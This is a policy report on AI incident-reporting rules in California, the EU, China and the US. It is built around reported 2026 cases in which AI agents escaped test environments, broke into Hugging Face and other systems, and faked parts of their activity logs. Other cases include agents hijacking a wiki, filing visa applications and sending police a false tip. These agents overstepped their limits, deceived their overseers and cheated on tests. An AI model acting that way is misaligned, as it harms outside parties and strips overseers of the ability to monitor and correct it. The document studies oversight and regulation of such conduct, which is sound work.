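On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that the company had counted more than 17,000 automated actions.

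Five days later OpenAI said the intruders were its own agents, running on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local.

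OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, to investigate. They found in late August that the agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, but it limited the inquiry to activity in the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards or its response had worked.

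### Applying the four categories

Arnold and Llerena, who work on AI law, examined the definition soon after OpenAI's announcement and concluded that the breach was arguably not reportable.

Under SB 53, theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Neither company has said that the agents took a frontier model's weights.

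The breach partly fits the law's catastrophe category. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human direction, which is one of the kinds of conduct the law lists, but the known damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

"Loss of control" describes the event well in ordinary language, since the agents left the environment that OpenAI had confined them to. But the event doesn't fit the law's loss-of-control category, which requires an injury, and the law doesn't define the term. When Bauer-Kahan raised the subject at the hearing, OpenAI's John Lindsay said that the term had technical and legal meanings and that he could not yet classify the incident.

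Deception is the only category that could plausibly apply, and it has three conditions:

1. The models must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable. They pointed out that agents may simply have used every available means to finish the task, and that nobody outside had reported whether they tried to hide it. The later finding about faked logs makes deception considerably easier to argue.
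2. The behaviour must have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI was running a test, but of hacking skill inside a closed environment, so the breach probably meets this condition.
3. The behaviour must have demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because an intrusion with no injuries and limited costs is a long way from mass death or a billion dollars of damage.

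The last condition is also hard to apply because the law sets no baseline for "increased". An official's answer would depend on what they had assumed models could already do.

Snow told the August hearing that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. He didn't explain which condition it had failed to meet, and he spoke before the investigators published their finding about the logs. He also said the state knew of the break-ins by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models only because the companies had disclosed them voluntarily. Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had come in through the state's portal. Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but didn't say whether it had received any.

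Even if the breach had been found reportable, OpenAI could have complied by sending the state a few confidential sentences within 15 days of discovering it. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more useful than anything the state would have received under the law.

But voluntary disclosure has its own gaps. Mission Local wrote that in September Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. Arnold and Llerena add that a voluntary system brings more scrutiny to companies that disclose incidents than to those that stay silent.

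### Proposals to widen the duty

GovAI's policy brief, written by Zaheed Kara, recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. Adding those incidents would matter less in California than it seems, because SB 53 already applies to models that a company uses only internally. The Hugging Face breach fell outside the law mainly because it caused too little harm, so dropping the injury requirement would do more to bring in similar cases.

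Kara's other recommendations deal with what happens after a report. He would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which could examine what OpenAI kept from METR and Redwood. Developers would have to preserve specified data, which is sensible because Anthropic found its own break-ins only by searching old records. He also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, since five days passed before the public learned whose agents had entered Hugging Face. Companies that reported early and candidly might receive some legal protection, as pilots do when they report to NASA.

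According to Kara, the same gaps exist in the EU, where OpenAI notified authorities of the breach but the rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

Arnold and Llerena instead argue that companies should report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Their examples are unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. The Hugging Face breach fits all three. Arnold and Llerena would also require companies to report model theft and loss of control even if no harm resulted, and would treat deception as one of several sufficient reasons to report.

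This principle has an advantage over a fixed list, because the duty can shrink as well as grow. Once officials understand a type of event, they can stop asking for reports of it. But a developer would have to guess what officials don't already know, and a company that wanted to avoid attention could decide that an event was unsurprising. To address this, Arnold and Llerena would let the agency write and revise detailed rules. They would also give it investigative powers, since officials often can't tell what to ask until after an incident. In this case, officials would have wanted to know, among other things, how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it.

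Neither proposal does much about AI systems below the computing threshold. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's law from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act with little supervision. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it has. Kyla Guru of Anthropic gave some support for this at the August hearing. She said that one of the models in her company's break-ins was not a frontier model, and she questioned whether the legal threshold was in the right place.

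Matias and Zhang are also concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In June 2026, they report, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what people do with it, so most incidents would go unreported if only developers had a duty to report them. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy a model.

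They accept that this would require improving the reporting system. There are no agreed standards for AI incident reports, and some models' training rewards them for misleading testers and investigators. New York's law also gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, so the state would need to make reporting easier and deal with conflicts of interest.

Their proposal is the broadest and would probably be the hardest to run. A state can explain its rules to a handful of frontier developers in a few meetings, as Snow's office began to do after the break-ins, but not to every business that adapts an open model. Many of those businesses would not recognise an incident if they had one.

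### The case for a narrow law

Legislators chose the narrow wording deliberately. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists the changes they had made to answer the bill's opponents. They had limited some reportable categories to incidents that caused actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030. Anthropic supported the bill, but the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

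SB 53 requires only a few reports, partly for political reasons. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, and Newsom was more likely to sign a narrower one. Wiener now says that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

There are also good practical arguments for a narrow duty. A company can quickly establish whether someone has died, but it might debate for weeks whether an event would change a regulator's view of risk.

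A wider law could also produce a very large number of reports. METR has found that AI models "routinely" try to cheat on its hardest tests. If developers had to report every such attempt, they would spend time describing ordinary behaviour, and officials would have to read the reports. Snow's division at the emergency office has other work, including helping California's more than 1,300 water districts defend themselves against hackers.

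Reporting duties can also discourage testing. A developer that has to report whatever a test reveals may run fewer or easier tests. SB 53 reduces this risk by excluding from its reporting duty any deception that a test was designed to bring out. Arnold and Llerena share the concern about incentives but would address it by setting minimum requirements for risk assessments.

The clarity argument works for death and injury but not for deception, because its three conditions are uncertain. The cost argument is weak as long as the required report is only a few sentences long. Arnold and Llerena therefore propose that companies report a wide range of events briefly, with the narrow categories kept for more demanding disclosures.

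The number of reports is the best reason to keep a threshold, but the threshold doesn't have to be injury. A rule covering any case where a model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission would be about as easy to apply as an injury rule. It would include the Hugging Face breach and the similar ones at Anthropic, and exclude cheating that stays inside a test.

### California's November 2026 recommendations

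In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The state's Government Operations Agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November after consulting the emergency office and four outside experts.

The agency recommends expanding the range of reportable incidents and cutting the normal reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The 24-hour deadline would apply to imminent catastrophic risks.

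Other recommendations would give the state information that doesn't depend on an incident or on a company's own report. Licensed independent organisations would test models throughout training and deployment and give regulators their full findings. The state might assign these evaluators itself instead of letting companies hire them. METR employee Rif Saurous had told a state Senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they assess.

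Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development. The state could cap recursive self-improvement, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. California would then be monitoring a trend in AI research as well as individual accidents.

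The recommendation that drew the most attention would let officials order the emergency shutdown of an AI model. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The emergency office would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

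The developer would be responsible first for containing a problem, and the state would step in only if the company could not or would not act. Developers would have to prepare with their cloud computing providers to halt training, disable agents and restrict access, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language news article. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The agency concedes that it would be hard to shut down models already running on independent outside servers, which would include many open-weight models.

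The state would probably not have used this power after OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face breach, because the company stopped the tests and deactivated the unreleased model. An order would have been more useful in the preceding weeks, but the state did not know about the problem then. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had already noticed similar misbehaviour by its agents but had not fixed it before they broke into Hugging Face.

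The shutdown power would therefore depend on broader reporting requirements. Officials could order a shutdown over a serious risk of losing control, but current law requires a developer to report a loss of control only after it has caused death or injury. Unless the legislature also changes that requirement, officials would have to learn of the danger from an evaluator, a whistleblower or a voluntary report by the company.

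The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he intends to work with them to turn the recommendations into law.

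## The EU AI Act's two reporting channels

European legislators passed a broader reporting law than California's in 2024, more than a year before Newsom signed SB 53. Their AI Act covers serious harm to health, property and fundamental rights as well as deaths, and a single case can be enough. Where a company reports depends on what it makes:

- A company that sells a high-risk AI system reports to a national authority under Article 73. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or ranks emergency patients by urgency.
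- A company that develops a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" reports to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

### Only one channel is open so far

The duty on model developers took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office has had formal powers to investigate and enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to the US law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025.

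The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the expected start date for Article 73. In May 2026, however, EU negotiators agreed on a package of simplifications called the Digital Omnibus. It moved several deadlines for high-risk systems to late 2027 and 2028 but left the rules for general-purpose models unchanged, according to the news site TechStory. Article 73 binds only companies that sell high-risk systems, so the postponement almost certainly delays it too.

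The package appears to be in force. One of its other changes puts the AI Office in charge of AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described this change as a proposal in March, but by August the Commission was listing it among the AI Office's current duties.

### Four harms and their deadlines

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four harms:

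- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. For example, the Act sets no minimum sum for property damage, whereas California's catastrophe category requires more than $1 billion. The word "indirectly" also broadens the definition, which would seem to cover a wrong reading of a scan that harms a patient only because a doctor acts on it. But the harm must have happened, so near misses don't count.

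Article 55 requires model developers to report "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. Specific deadlines come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, lists the Code's deadlines, which mostly match those in Article 73.

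| Harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

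Article 73 also sets a two-day limit for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. These limits are maximums, and a company must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did. It can send an incomplete report first.

Reports under the Code cover much more than California's four items. A developer's first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, the company's response and any action the company recommends to officials. The developer then sends updates every four weeks. A final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, adds the root cause and any related patterns, which can include data on near misses. The AI Office can learn of near misses this way, but only after one of the harms in the table has occurred.

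### One death and several reports

Suppose Article 73 has come into force, and a German company sells hospitals a triage program built on an American developer's general-purpose model. The developer updates the model, and the program begins to misread a common abbreviation in nurses' notes. A patient it ranked as low priority dies in the waiting room.

The hospital will probably notice first. If its staff identify a serious incident, the hospital must tell the company that sells the program and then the national authority. The company has at most ten days to report the death to the authority in the country where it happened. The company must also investigate, but it can only test its own program and can't inspect the model.

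The national authority must then notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has taken any action itself.

The developer may be the last to find out, because Article 73 doesn't require the company to tell the developer. Once the developer reasonably suspects that its model contributed to the death, it has ten days under the Code to inform the AI Office. Its report could include the most useful fact in the case, that the trouble began with an update other customers also received.

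The Commission would now have a report from each channel, but the Act does not assign anyone to compare them. In answers published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission pointed to existing procedures for cooperation between national authorities and the AI Office. Under these procedures, either can propose joint investigations, and a national authority that can't get information about a model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. An authority would make such a request only if it already suspected the model. The European AI Board, on which every member state has a seat, only advises and coordinates.

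This gap matters most when the harm is spread across countries. Ten similar deaths in five countries could look to five national authorities like unrelated software faults. The AI Office is best placed to see that they share a cause, provided someone there reads the national notices alongside the developer's report.

Older laws also affect where companies report. If the triage program counts as a medical device, the company reports only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations under the AI Act, and the death goes to medical-device regulators under their own rules. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes a similar arrangement in the financial sector. Banks report computer failures under a separate law and file an extra report under the AI Act only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions.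 Companies avoid filing the same report twice, but an official who wants to see every AI failure has another set of records to check.

The split narrows if one company makes both the model and the program, because the AI Office generally supervises both. While Article 73 is postponed, the AI Office would learn of the death only if the developer reported it or someone volunteered the information.

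### Cyberattacks in the guidance but not in the statute

The Commission has written separate guidance for the two channels. Its consultation draft on Article 73 (European Commission, 2025) does not cover general-purpose models. For those, the Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 and has also issued guidelines on developers' obligations.

Fischer and Presta note that those guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. The Code also treats these breaches as serious incidents and sets the five-day limit. The statute lists only the four harms, so a cyberattack counts if it causes one of them and otherwise arguably doesn't.

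A company that has signed the Code has promised to report serious breaches in any case. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an article on the Italian news site Punto Informatico. A company that hasn't signed could argue that it must report to the AI Office only what the statute lists, and the EU's courts would have to decide.

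The Commission's reading fits the Act's aims. Developers of the most advanced models must address the risks of cyber offences and of AI acting outside human control, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), and it would be strange not to require a report when such a danger materialises. But legislators wrote a closed list of harms, and guidelines can't add to it. Neither the Act nor the Code's deadlines mention a model that escapes human control without attacking anyone. Gomez and colleagues found a similar weakness in harm-based triggers generally.

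### The Hugging Face breach in Brussels

OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on 19 July 2026, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). It also informed the Commission before going public, as Anthropic did with its own break-ins. Counted from 19 July, OpenAI's notice to the Commission came well within the Code's five-day limit.

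An earlier notice would have been more useful, since OpenAI had already seen models escaping their test environment in late May, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI probably had no duty to report those escapes, even under the Code, unless they amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. California's emergency office had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose, but the Commission could demand more. It issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August, without naming the recipients.

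In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Members of the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement, contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, officials asked about every instance in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. These questions go beyond what a report on a single incident would cover. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the models itself.

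Fischer and Presta call this an investigation, as did several news outlets. But in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Bloomberg also reported that the cases could worsen relations with the United States, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

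The companies have two possible defences, and lawyers disagree about both.

One is that nobody suffered a listed harm. According to Fischer and Presta, the definition arguably doesn't cover the breach, since it caused no death, injury, infrastructure failure, rights infringement or serious property damage. The best counter-argument is probably that the breach infringed the fundamental right to data protection. That would depend on whether the agents reached personal data, and Fischer and Presta write that most of the reported attacks by AI agents did not expose any. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

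The other defence is that the models were still under test. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis from the think tank CEP, Küsters reads the reporting duty as tied to market access as well. OpenAI attributes the breach mainly to the unreleased model. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and if that model was already on the European market, the exemption is a weaker defence. The German site Hardwareluxx notes in *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* that the exemption doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions, and a laboratory test might count as one once an agent is loose on the internet.

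According to a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico, officials will not apply the Act during testing, but they consider it applicable once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as they believe happened with Hugging Face. This reading would cover the cases people worry about most, but it works poorly for prevention, because a developer's duty to contain a model matters before the model escapes.

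The Commission may never have to decide whether the breach was a serious incident. Bloomberg's sources suggested it could instead treat the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which falls under a separate obligation from reporting.

### Two more OpenAI incidents

OpenAI's other reports to Brussels suggest that it isn't sure where the threshold lies either. The German website that its agents hijacked in May was a wiki for software developers. The agents were allowed only to read the site, but they posted about 18,000 messages on it, apparently to gather tips for their task. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. The wiki did not clearly suffer any of the four harms.

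The same month, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported this and noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

The wiki case also showed a detection problem that a better definition would not solve. Outside researchers found the takeover, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught it.

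Still, an established recipient for reports seems to help. When an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company took a month to tell the government, and did so by writing to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for the delay.

### China's reporting rules

According to Wei and Heim, only the EU and China had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. China's duty, unlike the EU's, applies when a provider discovers illegal content. Article 14 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, requires the provider to stop generating the content, remove it, retrain the model to correct the problem and report to the authorities. The provider must also act against people who use the service for illegal activities, and report them.

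Illegal content in China includes much political speech, so a chatbot's remark about the government could be reportable while a dangerous malfunction that produced no illegal content was not. China's measures also exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A break-in during an internal test would therefore fall outside them, and OpenAI could argue that such a break-in also falls outside the EU's Act.

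Break-ins fall under separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, brought into force on 1 November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure must report the more serious incidents within one hour, and most other network operators within four. These deadlines are far shorter than the EU's. The rules cover damage to networks and data whatever the cause, so an attack by an AI agent counts the same as one by a human hacker.

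The operator of the affected network has the duty to report. If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory broke into another company's network, the victim would have to report the break-in, and might not know that an AI system was responsible. The developer would have to file a report only if its own network had suffered serious enough damage.

Under these rules at the end of 2025, China had no separate reporting channel for AI. Officials responsible for online content would hear about a model's illegal output, and cybersecurity officials would hear about the damage its agents did to networks. Each group has a clear remit, but if a fault in one model caused both problems, they could be reported as two unrelated incidents.

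## Government AI reporting channels in the United States and the United Kingdom

The United States divides reports about AI among more groups of officials than China, which has two. Fischer and Presta found no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report an AI agent that breaks out of a test. Several federal offices still collect information about dangers from AI, but each covers a different kind of danger, and companies supply most of the information voluntarily.

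Many of these offices have "super intelligence" in their names because President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 telling agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. The two terms mean the same thing in law for now, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Trump also asked his science adviser to draft a new legal definition, which could change which products existing laws cover if Congress adopted it.

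By late 2026 the main federal channels were these:

| Recipient | What it receives | Is reporting compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Early access to new models, to assess their hacking ability | No |
| Clearinghouse led by the Treasury | Flaws in software that need fixing | No |
| Commerce Department's testing center, and the NSA | Cases in which an AI agent oversteps its limits, including near misses | No |
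| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and law enforcement | Cyberattacks and breaches | Where existing law requires it |
| Super Intelligence Force, at the White House | Incidents involving a company's models | The Force says so, but has named no penalty |

### Classified assessments of hacking ability

The first two channels come from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

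A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other trusted partners. Officials and the developer choose those partners together, aiming to help critical infrastructure operators defend themselves. Developers can refuse to take part, and the order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

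The clearinghouse deals with flaws in ordinary software. The Treasury leads it, with the NSA and CISA, the civilian agency for cyber defence. AI companies and infrastructure operators can use it to avoid duplicating one another's searches and to agree on which flaws to fix first.

The order creates no duty to report incidents. Its section on crime directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. When an agent breaks in without instructions, there is no such person to prosecute. The order therefore covers capabilities and attackers but does little to address accidents, which became the main news about AI agents a few weeks later.

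The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the voluntary review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model, and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run the clearinghouse.

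In early August, the White House presented the finished framework to companies at a meeting but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* cites unnamed sources who said the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before their release. One source said the government had in effect told companies they would know a frontier model when they were making one.

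Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret. Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a published benchmark could show adversaries which attack methods the government can detect. But Hickok points out that officials don't have to give Congress even an unclassified summary, and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, has no role. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the NSA applies its threshold consistently. An annual count of the models the NSA assessed, and of those that crossed the threshold, would give Congress some information without revealing how the tests work.

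### The Commerce Department's testing center

Before the order, the government's main contact with AI developers was a small center in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. The center began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

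Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after their release. The June order does not mention the center, but it requires officials to consult NIST's director. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* reported that the center had announced new testing agreements shortly before the order and then had to take the announcement down.

The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Officials hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

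The Associated Press also reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the center's staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

The center had already stopped publishing its evaluations by August, when members of Congress began asking why, so the new reporting line may not be the cause. Either way, the public now learns less from the only federal office that used to publish tests of AI models. For a monitoring body, that is a more immediate problem than possible political interference, which outsiders would find hard to prove.

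The center's purpose has also become less clear. The White House encourages AI companies to set up their own testing teams and hire outside auditors. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing plays if companies do that. One possible answer is that a company can restrict an outside auditor's access or dismiss the auditor, but can't dismiss a government tester. That advantage is limited as long as companies can refuse to give the government any access.

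### Reports about agents that overstep their limits

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, and the center again became a place to send reports. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator has set.

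The definition differs from California's in several ways:

- It doesn't require any injury or damage, and an incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company.
- It covers training and testing as well as public use.
- It extends beyond hacking. The examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised contact with outsiders and misuse of physical machinery.
- It comes with a separate definition of a near miss: an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

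The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's network causes both, while one that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident.

They also exclude actions that an attacker has induced, for example through a prompt injection, which is a hidden instruction planted in text that the agent reads. The exclusion is sound, because an attack needs a different remedy from an agent that ignores its limits. However, a company may not know which it faces until it has investigated, and staff who assume an attack may never report the incident to the people who study control failures.

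The word "significant" is also open to interpretation. The agencies list severity scores as a subject for future work and ask each company to set its own criteria in the meantime, so two companies could treat the same event differently.

*When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a National Law Review article by lawyers, recommends that companies first meet any legal reporting duties, including reports of cyberattacks to CISA and law enforcement. They can then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to the Commerce center and the NSA's center for AI security. The agencies want these voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, since a standard cyberattack report may include little about either.

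Companies should also keep copies of the model and logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions. Although these practices are voluntary, the lawyers expect them to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, so a company that ignores them could face trouble in court.

The practices are mostly guidance for developers and give less help to the companies that AI agents harm, although they ask developers to notify those companies and accept reports from them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action that four AI developers had disclosed between July and October. He thought the true number was probably over 80, though his firm sells security services and so he has an interest in the subject. About half of the incidents reached an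 outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an AI agent at the time.

NIST may extend the division between attacks and accidents to its general guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it began considering a two-part revision after a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and the other misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

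### Anthropic's disclosures and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials named in Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection regulator; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

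The Force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in AI, so its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the Force is also expected to examine how companies now report AI breaches, hacks and other incidents. Its main task, in Trump's words, is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence".

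That combination could make officials reluctant to hear or pass on news of a serious incident at an American developer, because such an incident is bad for the lead that the Force has to protect. Wei and Heim saw a similar reluctance in regulators whose own performance was at issue.

The first test came within days, on 8 October, when Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted visa applications through the department's website during testing. The model had filed one in May and 19 in August. In a separate incident, a model being tested had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on 18 July. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip. The police learned of the incident in early October and complained about the delay.

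The Force responded that companies must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and act quickly to repair any harm. It called this a national security duty, not an option, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays reporting by Axios. TVN24's Polish news report *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* adds that the Force demanded full openness from Anthropic towards the public and everyone affected, expected companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and said it would not tolerate late reports.

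A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the Force chose Michael to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer. It also asked the president's science advisers to examine three areas of risk. *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, lists these as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability.

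Michael's process will apparently cover more than the agencies' definition of a control incident. Hoefer notes that the Force is also interested in jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules. The agencies would exclude a jailbreak if the user's instructions caused the behaviour.

Faster disclosure would not have helped much in Philadelphia, because Anthropic was unaware of the tip for most of the delay. OpenAI told Australia about its agent's breach of the Medicare portal 84 days after it happened, but had known about it for only about a month. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten the time before discovery. The agencies' advice on monitoring agents and keeping logs addresses that earlier delay, but it is voluntary.

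Reporting deadlines matter more when a company knows about an incident and stays silent. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

### Enforcement without a reporting law

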